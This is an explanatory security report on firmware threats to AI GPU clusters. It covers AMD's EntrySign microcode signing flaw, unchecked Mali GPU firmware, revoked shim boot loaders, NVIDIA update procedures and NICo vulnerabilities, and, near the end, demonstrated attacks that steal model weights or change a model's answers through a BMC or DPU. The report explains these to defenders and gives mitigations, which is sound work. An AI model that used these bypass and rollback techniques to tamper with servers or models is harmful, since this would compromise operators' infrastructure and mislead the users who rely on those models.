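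CISA scored CVE-2025-12007 at 8.4, higher than Supermicro did, because it assumed that an attacker on the machine would need no special privileges. The record, which appears in GCVE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), shows no known exploitation. Supermicro's lower score fits the published research better. But Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* points out that an attacker with no access to the machine could trick an administrator into installing the malicious image. The usual advice to download firmware only from the vendor guards against this.

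### AMD's unsuitable hash function

A processor carries out some of its instructions by running small programs stored inside the chip, called microcode. AMD and Intel release new microcode to fix flaws in processors they have already sold, and the processor checks the vendor's signature before loading it.

In September 2024, researchers at Google told AMD that they could make its processors load microcode AMD had never signed, a flaw Google later named EntrySign. AMD sent its customers a fix in December, and the two companies planned to announce the flaw together on 3 February 2025. But in January, ASUS mentioned the fix in its release notes for a motherboard's start-up firmware, and people online began discussing how to extract it. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post on a security mailing list, collects this discussion and Google's advisory.

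The flaw was in the hash function. A signature protects a file only if nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. AMD used CMAC (Cipher-based Message Authentication Code), which is designed for a sender and a receiver who share a secret key. The sender uses the key to compute a short code from a message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check that nobody changed the message on the way. CMAC protects only against people who don't have the key, because anyone who has it can follow the calculation step by step and adjust a different message until it produces the same code.

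Every AMD processor needs the key to do the check, so AMD had in effect given a copy to each of its customers. Google's explanation, which Solar Designer reproduced in March 2025, lists several ways to extract the key from a chip, such as reading its permanent memory with an electron microscope. The key that the researchers recovered from an old first-generation Zen processor was the example printed in NIST's document on CMAC, and AMD had reused it until at least the fourth generation. A random key would have delayed the attack, but extracting it from one chip would still have exposed every processor with the same key.

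AMD relied on CMAC for both the microcode and its public key, which the processor, like the CV-10, stores only as a hash. The researchers never obtained AMD's signing key, but they made new public keys that matched the stored hash, which let them sign microcode with their own keys. They also produced malicious microcode that matched a signature AMD had made for something else.

As a demonstration, Google published microcode that made the processor's random number instruction return 4 every time. The microcode also sets a flag that marks the number as invalid, so that correctly written software ignores it.

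The attacker needs administrator control of the physical server, outside any virtual machine. On a company's own server, someone with that control can already read most of what the machine does. The flaw matters more for confidential computing, which lets a customer rent a virtual machine whose memory even the cloud provider can't read. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, depends on the processor behaving as AMD designed it. A provider's administrator, or someone who had stolen that administrator's password, could have used malicious microcode to bypass that protection. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) also warns of damage to the part of the start-up firmware that keeps running beneath the operating system. A processor loses its loaded microcode when the power goes off, so the attacker has to load it again after each restart.

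AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. A separate security processor in the chip installs the new check before the main processor cores can load any microcode. The server's manufacturer has to supply the fix in new start-up firmware. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating system update alone isn't enough, and extends the list of affected processors to the fifth generation.

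A server that never gets the new start-up firmware can't load microcode newer than AMD's release of 27 October 2025, so it will also miss later microcode fixes for unrelated flaws.

As a stopgap, Linux developers made the kernel load only microcode whose SHA-256 hash is on a built-in list. Ubuntu's notice lists 13 kernel changes connected with the flaw. Some add processor models the developers had forgotten, and others correct the version checks for particular models. The hash list helps protect an otherwise healthy server from a bad microcode file, but an attacker with administrator control can load a different kernel that has no such list.

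### GPU firmware that nobody checks

Some devices don't store their own firmware. Whenever they start, a driver in the operating system copies the firmware into them from an ordinary file. This saves the manufacturer the cost of a storage chip and lets new firmware arrive with a driver update. It is safe as long as the device checks the firmware's signature.

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small computers, don't check whether the firmware for the microcontroller that schedules their work has been altered. In *MOLE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) loaded altered firmware onto this microcontroller and used it to write a recognisable value into both ordinary memory and memory that was supposed to be off limits.

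That protected memory belongs to a trusted execution environment, which protects work on a GPU roughly as confidential computing protects a virtual machine. Research designs such as StrongBox, CAGE and MyTEE keep a user's data encrypted while it passes through the operating system and decrypt it only in protected memory, where the GPU works on it. To keep the trusted code small, the designers left out parts of the system that seemed irrelevant to security, including the microcontroller's firmware. But the microcontroller is part of the GPU and can reach whatever the GPU can, so malicious firmware can read the data once it has been decrypted.

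Hasan (2025) reports in *FAARM* that MOLE can copy data out at more than 40 megabytes a second, fast enough to take a 4-gigabyte AI model in less than two minutes. The firmware can also change an AI model's answers while the system appears to work normally. The attacker needs control of the operating system's kernel, a situation these environments are designed to withstand.

Adding a check is hard because it has to run in the trusted part of the system. An attacker who controls the kernel could remove a check that ran in the kernel. Lu and colleagues count about 5,000 lines of code in a trusted environment of this kind and about 60,000 lines related to the firmware. Moving all the firmware-related code inside would make the trusted code 13 times as large, with more room for new flaws.

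Owners can't easily inspect the firmware either, since Arm doesn't publish the source code. Arm gives the code to device makers under confidentiality agreements, and some of them post the finished firmware files on GitHub. Lu and colleagues warn that a convincing fake page could fool a developer looking for those files.

Hasan's proposal, FAARM, checks firmware in the secure monitor, the most privileged layer of software on an Arm processor. The monitor checks the vendor's signature and the version number, copies the firmware into the microcontroller's memory, and locks that memory so that the kernel can't replace the firmware afterwards. In Hasan's tests, hashing the file and checking the signature took 1.34 milliseconds on average, and locking took another 0.22. A GPU typically takes more than 100 milliseconds to start, so the total of 1.56 milliseconds adds less than 2%.

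Those figures come from a simulation run in an online notebook without a Mali GPU. They show that checking a signature is quick on a cloud computer, as expected. The time on a phone chip could be quite different, and Hasan says tests on real hardware still need to be done.

Another problem is that the version rule, as written, requires each image to have a higher version number than the last one the monitor accepted. Mali firmware is loaded every time the GPU starts, so the monitor would accept version 7 once and refuse it at the next start. The CV-10's rule avoids this by accepting a version equal to the minimum.

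Hasan suggests that the danger extends to cloud accelerators, which seems too broad for the GPUs in most AI clusters. Lu and colleagues describe a separate security processor in NVIDIA's GPUs that verifies firmware, and say that AMD doesn't allow modified firmware on its GPUs. They add that NVIDIA has released few details about the design, so outsiders can't easily judge how good the check is. A cluster may also contain less familiar devices that load their firmware from the server, and an operator would have to ask each maker whether the device checks it.

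### Eleven forgotten boot loaders

The CV-10 refuses old images because it stores a minimum version. A server's start-up firmware can't easily do this for the programs it launches, because they come from many organisations that each number their versions differently. Instead, the firmware accepts any program signed under a key in its trust store unless the program is on the dbx blocklist. It therefore keeps accepting an old program with known flaws until someone adds that program to the blocklist.

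In February 2026, ESET, a Slovak security company, reported eleven such programs to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. All were old versions of shim, a small boot loader that most Linux distributions use. Microsoft signs a distribution's shim once. The shim contains the distribution's public key and uses it to check the next program, usually a larger boot loader called GRUB 2. This lets the distribution update GRUB 2 without asking Microsoft for another signature.

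Some of the eleven shims came from Linux distributions, including Red Hat, Oracle and openSUSE. According to CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass*, others came with disk-wiping and diagnostic tools, and one with the exam software of Finland's Matriculation Examination Board. An attacker with administrator control could copy one of the old shims onto any computer that trusted Microsoft's 2011 certificate authority, even if it ran a different operating system and had none of these products installed. The attacker could then run malicious code before the operating system started.

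Each old shim accepts every program signed with the key inside it, so ESET's researchers didn't need a new flaw. There can be fewer than ten such programs or nearly a hundred, with dates from 2013 to 2025. Oracle's shim, for example, accepts a copy of GRUB 2 with a flaw that lets unsigned code run and has been public since 2015.

Since version 15.3, shim has defended against this with SBAT (Secure Boot Advanced Targeting), which sets a minimum security version for boot programs, much like the CV-10's counter. But shim itself enforces the minimum, so an attacker can avoid it by starting the computer with a shim that predates SBAT. One of the eleven, from Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.2, would load versions of GRUB 2 that SBAT has since blocked.

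Some of the old shims also have a flaw of their own, CVE-2026-10797. A signed program records the length of its signature in two places. The affected shims used one value when checking the signature and the other when checking whether the signing certificate had been revoked. An attacker could alter the second value so that the revocation check examined the wrong data. Shim's developers fixed the flaw almost ten years before ESET's report, but it had no CVE number until then, and the signed copies containing it remained valid.

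Microsoft added all eleven to the dbx on 9 June 2026, 113 days after ESET's report. Most Windows computers get the new list automatically, and Linux users can get it through LVFS.

Revoking programs one at a time uses up the space a computer sets aside for revocations, typically 32 kilobytes. After a GRUB 2 flaw called BootHole in 2020, Microsoft had to revoke three certificates and 150 individual programs, which took 10 kilobytes. Eleven more entries at 48 bytes each need only about half a kilobyte, so the space will last if old shims keep turning up in small numbers. Nobody knows how many are left, because there is no complete record of what Microsoft signed before 2017, when outside reviewers began documenting every new shim in public.

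HD Moore, head of the security company runZero, called the discovery "a solid rebuke of the entire secure boot model" in an interview quoted in TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight*. ESET is more hopeful, because each report shrinks the pool of vulnerable shims and the newer shims are easier to track. Both views can be right, since Secure Boot handles catalogued programs reasonably well, but an attacker needs only one that has not been catalogued.

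CERT/CC recommends that operators of large numbers of machines test first, and update the trusted certificates and boot programs before installing the new dbx. A server may refuse to start if the updates are installed in the wrong order. ESET chose not to publish the old shims as signs of an attack because they are part of legitimate products, and finding one on a server doesn't mean anyone has broken in.

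### Why a first patch can fail

In all four cases, the attacker must already have a high level of control over the machine. The attacks still matter for confidential computing and protected GPU memory because those protections are supposed to keep out the administrator. With a BMC or a boot loader, the attacker gains access that can survive reinstalling the operating system.

In both the Supermicro flaws and the shim flaw of 2026, one piece of code checked some data, and another used different data from the same file. The remedy is to verify exactly the bytes that the device will use, and to prevent anyone from changing them between the check and the use.

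A patch can block the researchers' example without fixing the underlying mistake. Supermicro's early fixes rejected tables that looked like the ones in the reports, but the BMC still relied on a table that its signature check didn't properly cover. Ordinary testing, such as changing one byte of the kernel, wouldn't have revealed this. Even the original, flawed BMC would have rejected that image because its hash would no longer have matched. To find the gap, a tester has to try to get a bad image accepted, and try again after each fix.

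Patches can also miss copies of the flaw. Supermicro used several versions of its check in different products, so fixing one didn't fix the others. Shim's developers fixed their source code, but some companies that had built their own signed copies didn't update them, and everyone else's computers kept accepting those copies.

AMD's fix also had to pass from AMD to the server makers and then to the owners, who had to restart their machines to install it. When a vendor announces a fix, operators should therefore check which firmware version contains the fix for their exact board, and whether a later notice has replaced it. An operator who installed Supermicro's September 2025 fix on an X13SEM-F would have had to update again four months later.

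Supermicro might have avoided much of this by reusing its design from the X12STL-F. When Binarly examined that motherboard in July 2025, the list of regions to hash was already fixed in the BMC's code, where an uploaded file couldn't change it.

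## How firmware reaches a GPU cluster

A vendor's fix protects a cluster only after the operator installs it on every affected part. On NVIDIA's AI servers, most firmware goes through the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), which sends each chip its own piece. Operators of large clusters usually run software that updates many servers at once. Even if the parts check signatures well, the operator still has to protect the accounts, passwords and machines that control the process.

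### Getting the package

Where operators get a firmware package depends on who built the server. For the DGX B300, one of the servers NVIDIA sells under its DGX name, NVIDIA's *About the nvfwupd Tool* directs operators to log in to the company's Enterprise Support Portal and download nvfwupd, its firmware update program. For servers built around NVIDIA's Grace and Vera processors, including the GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin racks, NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the same program directs operators to the company's application engineers for a signed package. Operators who buy from Lenovo, Dell or another server maker normally go to that company for the package.

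Server makers can't always pass on NVIDIA's own firmware files. The *DGX GB200 Firmware Update Guide* (NVIDIA, 2025) warns that the packages for NVIDIA's DGX version of the GB200 differ from those for the reference design. An operator with GB200 racks from two makers may therefore need two sets of packages for nearly identical hardware.

Getting fixes through a server maker can also add a delay. Dell's *DSA-2026-108* (2026) passes on an NVIDIA fix for DOCA-Host, software that runs on a server and works with NVIDIA's network cards, and links to a separate Dell download. The flaw's CVE number is from 2025 and Dell's advisory is from 2026, but these dates don't show how long Dell's customers waited. DOCA-Host isn't firmware, but firmware fixes can follow the same route. An operator who reads only NVIDIA's security bulletins may learn of a flaw before the server maker has a package that fixes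 it.

### From the update program to the chips

nvfwupd sends the package to the BMC through Redfish, the standard BMC interface that fwupd also uses. The package follows PLDM (Platform Level Data Model), a standard that covers both the format of firmware packages and the messages that pass each piece to the right chip inside the server.

A GB200 rack consists of flat units called trays. Each compute tray contains two processors and four GPUs, and NVIDIA's guide gives this order for updating one:

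1. **Compare.** The operator gives nvfwupd the package, the BMC's address and a login. The program lists the versions on the tray beside those in the package.
2. **Update the BMC.** nvfwupd uploads the BMC's own package. In NVIDIA's example this takes 13 minutes.
3. **Cut the power.** The BMC has too little memory to hold another package, so the operator removes even the standby power to clear it. The BMC answers again after two or three minutes.
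4. **Update the other chips.** nvfwupd uploads a larger package for the HMC, a second management controller that looks after the processors and GPUs. Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware*, written for the newer GB300, confirms that the HMC package also updates the processors and GPUs.
5. **Activate.** The operator cuts the power again, starts the tray and checks the versions.

The "Up-To-Date" column in the program's list in step 1 compares the tray's firmware with the package on hand, so it doesn't show whether NVIDIA has released something newer. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the column shows "Yes" for a security chip whose firmware on the tray is newer than the version in the package. The column shows "No" for parts that the package doesn't cover, which is why 16 of the tray's 33 entries still show "No" after a fully successful update in the guide.

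Some of those entries are for ERoTs (external roots of trust), small security chips that check the firmware of a neighbouring chip. Each compute tray has six such entries, for the BMC, the HMC, the two processors and two FPGAs (chips with reprogrammable circuits). The GPUs have no ERoT entries, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that NVIDIA's GPUs contain their own security processor.

External roots of trust (ERoTs) have firmware too, and it arrives in the same packages as the firmware they check. NVIDIA's guide lists their version numbers but doesn't explain how much of an image they verify, which keys they hold or whether they reject old versions. These details affect what an attacker could get past an ERoT. On Supermicro's X13SEM-F board, the root of trust checked only the BMC's bootloader, and researchers got an altered kernel past it. NVIDIA's design may well be better, but an operator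 can't confirm that from the update guide.

### The spare copy

Many of these parts keep two copies of their firmware so that a failed update doesn't leave them unable to start. A successful update replaces one copy, and a step called background copy then overwrites the other with the new version.

On the DGX B200, an eight-GPU server, the operator has to start this copy step for the BMC and the start-up firmware. For the GPU tray, NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* tells the operator only to check that the copy has finished. nvfwupd also has a command for the copy, with an optional mode that waits up to ten minutes by default for the two copies to match.

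If an operator doesn't copy the fixed firmware over the backup, the server runs the fixed version but keeps the flawed one in reserve. If the main copy later fails, the server could start from the flawed one, unless a minimum version prevents it. But copying immediately removes the version the operator might want to return to. It seems sensible to wait until the new version has run properly for a while, then make the copy and check that it has finished.

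A B200 that has missed several releases may need more than one update. NVIDIA changed how its GPU firmware stores data, so older versions can't update directly to the newest. The operator first installs a "transition" package, restarts, and then installs the current one. Operators therefore have a good reason to keep some old, validly signed packages, although an attacker also needs old packages for a rollback.

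### Network cards take another route

Some firmware doesn't go through the BMC. For the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 network cards in GB200 trays, NVIDIA tells administrators to copy the firmware onto the server and install it from the operating system. NVIDIA's sample script does this for four ConnectX-7 cards and two BlueField-3 cards on every GB200 tray in the cluster, answering "yes" to every confirmation prompt.

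Lenovo's procedure for the GB300 is similar, but the ConnectX-8 needs a separate update for each port. A rack has 18 trays with four ports each, so it needs 72 of these updates. A script can run them, but it can miss any port that is offline at the time. Solid-state drives need another program, and Lenovo gives separate steps for two kinds of drive.

The cards check the firmware's signature themselves, so a tampered image should fail whichever route it takes. The update script has no comparable protection. Because it runs with full privileges on every server, someone who alters it can cause serious trouble without malicious firmware. Operators should review and protect update scripts as carefully as the images.

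### The packages in one GB200 rack

NVIDIA's guide lists ten files for a DGX GB200 rack, besides the release notes:

| File | What it updates | Supplier of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Compute BMC | The BMC in each compute tray and its ERoT | NVIDIA |
| Compute HMC | The HMC, processors, GPUs, FPGAs and their ERoTs | NVIDIA |
| BlueField-3 | Network processors | NVIDIA |
| ConnectX-7 | Network cards | NVIDIA |
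| Switch BMC | The BMC, FPGA and ERoTs in each switch tray | NVIDIA |
| Switch CPLD | Four chips with basic control logic | NVIDIA |
| Switch BIOS | The switch tray's start-up firmware and an ERoT | NVIDIA |
| NVOS | The switch tray's operating system | NVIDIA |
| Power supply | The units that convert mains power | Delta |
| Power shelf controller | The computer that manages those units | Delta |

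Nine of the ten are firmware, and the other, NVOS, is an operating system. The list is short because NVIDIA packs many parts into one file. A 72-GPU rack has 18 compute trays and, in NVIDIA's example, nine switch trays. The guide shows 33 version entries for a compute tray and 16 for a switch tray, so a rack has 18 × 33 + 9 × 16 = 738 entries, not counting the power shelves. A few of these entries describe settings rather than firmware.

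NVIDIA, Delta and Virtium are the only hardware suppliers named in the guide. Virtium makes the solid-state drive in the switch trays. The DGX H100 has more suppliers, partly because NVIDIA didn't make its main processors. An operator of GB200 racks has fewer suppliers to follow but depends more on NVIDIA.

The actual number of suppliers is probably higher, because the table has no file for the drives in the compute trays and nvfwupd also supports power shelves from LiteOn and Megmeet. File names don't always identify the supplier, since the firmware for Delta's power supplies has a name beginning with "NVIDIA". A bundle can also contain code from companies not named in the guide, and an operator would need a software bill of materials to find them.

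The power shelves are also the least documented part of the rack. NVIDIA gives their update commands but doesn't mention whether the shelves check signatures. They may do so anyway, since many devices have checks that their manuals leave out. Operators could ask Delta or NVIDIA, because a shelf that accepted any file would be protected only by its password and the limits on network access to it.

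### How this differs from LVFS

Anyone can browse LVFS, see which versions a vendor has published and scan the files. To get firmware from NVIDIA, operators need a customer account or a contact at the company. Some of the instructions are behind the same login. For example, the public GB200 guide refers readers who want to update several systems at once to chapters 17 to 19 of another guide, which comes with the nvfwupd download. Operators also need a licence for NVIDIA Mission Control, its data centre management product, to use the update function built into NVIDIA's cluster software. Without the licence, they have to run nvfwupd separately.

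The restrictions probably do little to keep the files from attackers, who could become customers or steal a customer's login. But they make it harder for independent researchers to get the firmware and find problems in it, such as the incomplete Supermicro fixes that outside scrutiny exposed.

nvfwupd also has no equivalent of LVFS's signed catalogue, so the operator has to notice a new release. Someone who kept old packages on the operator's file server could delay a fix without tampering with any image.

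NVIDIA's system suits clusters better in one respect, because each DGX release is a "recipe" of firmware and software versions that belong together. NVIDIA says the installation will succeed only if the operator follows the latest recipe. With a general catalogue of separate updates, the operator has to work out which combinations are safe, although fwupd can also install a tested set of versions.

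### AMD's accelerators and the cloud providers' chips

AMD's public documents describe a similar arrangement for its Instinct GPUs. Release notes for ROCm, AMD's software for programming them, list the versions of a PLDM firmware bundle that match each software release. Operators generally get the bundle from the company that built the server. AMD's Linux driver also loads some firmware into the GPU from ordinary files at every start, and a security processor inside the GPU checks those files. Operators therefore have to update both the bundle on the board and the files that come with the operating system, and can easily forget one of them.

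Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, TPUs and Trainium, and rent them out through their clouds. Google has said that its servers check signatures on BMC firmware, start-up firmware and the operating system, and that it designed a security chip, Titan, for this purpose. Amazon has described a chip in its Nitro server design that controls access to the server's firmware storage, so the main processor can't rewrite the firmware. These descriptions cover the companies' servers in general, and both have published much less about how an update reaches a TPU or a Trainium chip.

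Customers who rent these chips don't download firmware packages and usually can't choose the version. This saves them a lot of work, and both companies have large security teams. But customers can't do much to check the installed firmware, and a mistake by the provider could affect many of them at once.

### Portal accounts and the local copy

Somebody who steals an operator's login to NVIDIA's portal can read documents and download firmware but can't change what NVIDIA has signed. A break-in at the portal would be worse, mainly because the attacker could tamper with nvfwupd. The ERoTs and chips check firmware but not programs running on an administrator's machine, so a tampered copy of nvfwupd would receive the BMC passwords that administrators type into it. OPSSHIELD's customers lost passwords and login keys in much the same way when an attacker replaced their updates. An operator can reduce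 the risk by comparing the program's hash with one from a separate source and running the program on a dedicated machine.

After the download, an operator who uses NVIDIA's Base Command Manager copies the packages to a particular folder on the cluster's head node, the server from which administrators run the others. The software finds packages only in that folder and can send one package to a whole rack with one command, so a wrong package there can affect every tray in the rack. NVIDIA provides a dry run that lists each part, its current version and the version it would receive, so an administrator can catch a wrong package before installing it.

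One sample listing in the GB200 guide shows three switch packages with "dbg-signed" in their names, and one sample command installs such a file on a switch. Most of the guide's other installation examples use files marked "prod-signed". The labels presumably mean debugging and production builds. If so, a customer's switch should refuse the debugging builds, but keeping them off the head node would still be safer.

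For security, NVIDIA also tells operators who use a debug token on a compute tray to remove the token afterwards and reset the stored data of the BMC, HMC and processors to factory condition. These tokens seem to unlock functions that are unavailable in normal firmware. The reset makes sense because changes made during debugging might otherwise stay on the tray. An operator who lets an outside engineer use a token should keep a record of it and confirm the reset.

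### BMC passwords and the management network

Anyone with a BMC's address and an administrator login can send it firmware. NVIDIA recommends setting this login once in Base Command Manager for the whole category of GB200 compute trays, so that each tray inherits it. This prevents the common problem of one tray with a forgotten password, but one stolen password may then give access to every compute tray in the cluster. The guide also prints factory passwords for several parts of the rack, so anyone who reads it knows the passwords an operator hasn't changed.

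Passwords can also leak on the way to the BMC. The sample commands in NVIDIA's and Lenovo's instructions use an option that skips the check of the BMC's certificate, so they will send the password to whatever machine answers at that address. The option is probably there because many BMCs have certificates that no authority has signed. Since version 2.1.3, nvfwupd has refused unencrypted connections unless the operator allows them.

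A GB200 rack has 81 of these management controllers, plus those in its power shelves. Each of the 18 compute trays has four (its BMC, its HMC and a BMC on each of two BlueField-3 cards), and each of the nine switch trays has one. An administrator can update a BlueField-3 card's BMC from a remote server over Redfish, according to NVIDIA's *CEC and BMC Firmware Operations*.

Operators normally put BMCs on a separate management network that ordinary users can't reach, but many organisations fail to do this. *Lights Out*, slides published in August 2026 by HD Moore of runZero, lists 82,455 BMCs that responded on the public internet and 130,430 in a sample of internal networks, though another table in the slides gives the public figure as 83,659. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported about 86,000 public and 120,000 internal devices.

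A separate study by a company called Lava found a much lower figure, 36,872 server management interfaces exposed to the internet across business, cloud and AI data centre infrastructure (Mitchell, 2026, *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*). Lava may have scanned differently or used a narrower definition. These figures show that tens of thousands of servers have BMCs on the internet, where they shouldn't be, but not how many belong to GPU clusters or how many an attacker could take over.

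The internal figure is more relevant to a well-run cluster, because its BMCs should never be on the public internet and the danger is an intruder already inside the company. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* advises operators to restrict BMC access to trusted addresses, use a dedicated management network or a secure VPN, and monitor the remaining access paths.

Isolating the network doesn't fully separate a server from its own BMC. On the DGX B300, an administrator can run nvfwupd on the server itself and reach the BMC through an internal connection. The BMC still requires a login, so a strong, unique password matters even on an isolated network. The firmware behind that login is also a concern, because NVIDIA's own security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in data centre BMC firmware and wrote working exploits for nine of them.

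### The controller that updates the whole fleet

NVIDIA has built a larger system, NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), for cloud companies that rent out whole GPU servers. This open-source software discovers new servers, manages their firmware, sets up their networks and cleans them between customers. Some NVIDIA documents call it NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller or NCX Infra Controller. It runs on at least three servers in the data centre it manages.

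NICo communicates with the BMCs only through Redfish, according to NVIDIA's *BMC and Out of Band Setup*, and it uses Redfish to install firmware. NVIDIA's *Firmware Updates* describes how NICo decides what to install by comparing the versions on each machine with a baseline. The operator defines this baseline of known and default versions for each server model, partly through files in a local firmware folder. For BlueField cards, the operator lists the accepted versions, and a card with any other version can trigger an automatic reinstallation.

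This is a good way to find servers that missed an update, but it also makes the list of accepted versions as sensitive as the firmware. Someone who could edit the list might get NICo to replace good firmware with an older, validly signed version, if the cards still accept it. The same page shows that the secure boot procedure for setting up BlueField cards is off by default.

NVIDIA says NICo updates a server when it first joins the cluster if its firmware is too old. After that, NICo updates servers only during approved maintenance periods and limits how many it updates at once. On GB200 racks, it also puts firmware updates and power operations in a safe order across all the trays, according to NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities*. Version 2.1 lets operators change the firmware catalogue while NICo is running, and NVIDIA has added rollouts that update a share of a site's racks at a time. These limits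 reduce the damage from a bad release, but an intruder with full control of NICo might be able to change them.

NVIDIA's *Overview* lists "The machine is untrustworthy" as one of NICo's design principles. A customer who rents a whole server controls its operating system, so NICo's designers assume that the server may be compromised when the customer returns it. But the servers have to accept NICo's commands even if NICo is compromised, because it holds their BMC passwords.

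According to NVIDIA's *What is NICo?*, NICo gives each device its own BMC credentials, so a password leaked from one server opens only that server, rather than a whole category of trays. But NICo stores all the passwords in a separate program called Vault. Operators can also connect several data centres to one central copy of NICo's web interface in the cloud. This may be convenient, but a break-in at the central interface could then affect every connected site.

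### The September 2026 flaws in NICo

On 22 September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 14 vulnerabilities in NICo, according to the Japanese news report *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (Security NEXT, 2026). The most serious, CVE-2026-65113, is a login or key built into the software. It scores 9.8 out of 10, which means an attacker needs only network access to the system, and no account or help from a user. Of the other flaws, five are rated high severity and eight medium. They include an important function that required no login, faulty certificate checks, and ways to inject commands into NICo's database or operating system.

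The flaws affect every version up to 1.9, and version 2.0 fixes them. A built-in credential is especially dangerous in open-source software because it is the same in every installation and may be readable in the published code. Security NEXT doesn't say which part of NICo the credential opens, so it is unclear whether an attacker could have reached the stored BMC passwords or the firmware settings. Its report mentions no attacks.

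Version 2.0 was already available when NVIDIA announced the flaws. Its release notes are dated 31 July, 53 days earlier. Operators who upgraded in August were protected before the public knew of the problem. Until the announcement, anyone could compare the source code of the two versions to look for what NVIDIA had fixed, while operators who had not upgraded were still vulnerable.

Upgrading removes the flaws but can't undo an earlier break-in. Operators whose old version of NICo was reachable from networks they don't fully control would be wise to change the BMC passwords it held and compare the firmware baselines with a trusted copy. A cluster that kept NICo on an isolated management network was in much less danger, since the score of 9.8 is for an attacker who can reach the software.

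## What malicious firmware could do in a GPU cluster

An intruder who controls a cluster's update system, or who gets an image past a component's signature check, can put malicious firmware on a server. What that firmware can do depends on which component it runs on. In a power supply, it can cut the power but cannot access the AI model. In a BMC or a network card, it may be able to read and change almost everything the server is working on.

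Four harms would matter most to the owner of an AI cluster. The evidence for them is uneven, and much of it comes from ordinary servers:

| Harm | Components | What attackers have done | What researchers have shown | What people infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or data | BMC, network card, GPU | No public case involving firmware | Taking over a server from its BMC | Copying a large model out of a cluster |
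| Silent corruption | Network processor, BMC | No public case | Changing a running model's answers | Steering a model while it trains |
| Disabling machines | BMC, GPU, power parts | Wiping servers' disks again and again | Making a server permanently unusable | Stopping a whole cluster at once |
| Persistence between customers | BMC | Surviving a reinstalled operating system | Surviving the handover of a rented server | Spying on the next customer |

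### Stealing a model

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Someone with a copy of them can run the model without paying to train it. The weights are stored on disk, pass through the server's main memory, and stay in the GPUs' memory while the model runs, so firmware that can read from any of these places could copy them.

The BMC has the widest access. According to Eclypsium, it can always reach the server's files, memory, screen and keyboard, because it needs them to reinstall a broken server. It can also send data out over the network.

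NVIDIA's offensive security team tested how far an intruder could get from there. It found 18 flaws in AMI's BMC firmware, which many server makers use, including NVIDIA. One flaw let the team run its own code on the BMC without logging in, and NVIDIA says the exploit wasn't difficult because the firmware lacked protections that are standard in modern software. From the BMC, the team used the remote console to change how the server started, then took control of its operating system without any user's password. Secure Boot was already off on that server, but the team confirmed that the BMC could also turn it off by rewriting the server's start-up settings. The disk wasn't encrypted, so an attacker could have copied a model from it. AMI has since patched the flaws.

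A second controller, the HMC, manages the GPUs, which gives them some separation from the BMC. In early 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the HMC of its eight-GPU Hopper servers, the generation that includes the H100. The flaw could allow an administrator on the BMC to become an administrator on the HMC, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) lists its severity as 8.1 out of 10. In September 2025 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw with almost the same description in its newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, according to GCVE (2025). An intruder in the HMC could send malicious firmware images to the processors and GPUs, although the chips should still check the signatures.

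An attacker must control the BMC before exploiting either flaw, as heise online's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* notes for the Hopper flaw. The public records list "information disclosure" as a possible result but don't specify what information. GBHackers' *NVIDIA Issues Warning About Severe Security Flaws Enabling Code Attacks* (2025) includes model weights, which the records don't mention.

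A network card may have a shorter route to the model weights. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, a study of how to enforce rules on AI chips, note that NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly, so data can move between servers without passing through the main processor. If a CV-10 had that access and ran malicious firmware, it could read the weights, and the operating system's security tools would not detect it. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode blocked such access when Petrie and Aarne wrote, so turning it on would make this attack harder.

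Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* argues that a back door in the BMC of an NVIDIA DGX server could be used to control the models, the training data and the results. This is a fair inference from what a BMC can reach, but only an inference, and Eclypsium sells tools for detecting such back doors.

The closest thing to a real theft is a second-hand account with few details. TIME's *Exclusive Report* (April 2025) covers a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. National security officials and data centre operators told Gladstone that someone had attacked a top US technology company's AI data centre and stolen intellectual property. The account doesn't name the company or mention firmware.

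### Changing a model's answers

According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), the company worked with NVIDIA to demonstrate an attack in October 2026 that changed what a model told its users. The attack started from a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors, such as NVIDIA's BlueField. From there the researchers could read and modify code and data in the server's memory, including the model's weights.

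Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes tests of an attack on AI hardware. In one, the model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no way to notice it.

The attacker needs network access to the DPU or the BMC, and the operator must have left certain protections off. NVIDIA said it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Joe FitzPatrick, an outside hardware security expert, found the results credible and called the attack fundamentally the same as others that abuse a device's direct access to memory. This similarity suggests that a well-configured cluster could prevent the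 attack.

The demonstration didn't involve a tampered vendor update. But malicious firmware on the DPU would have at least as much access as an intruder logged in to it, and would be harder to remove.

A coding assistant may be a more tempting target than a medical chatbot. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could push a model towards "selecting an unsafe dependency", meaning outside code with a known weakness. If thousands of programmers used that assistant, the weakness could spread to many other companies' software. Geller also reports that the easiest place to attack is the operating system and drivers of the machine running the model, so an attacker may not need to compromise firmware.

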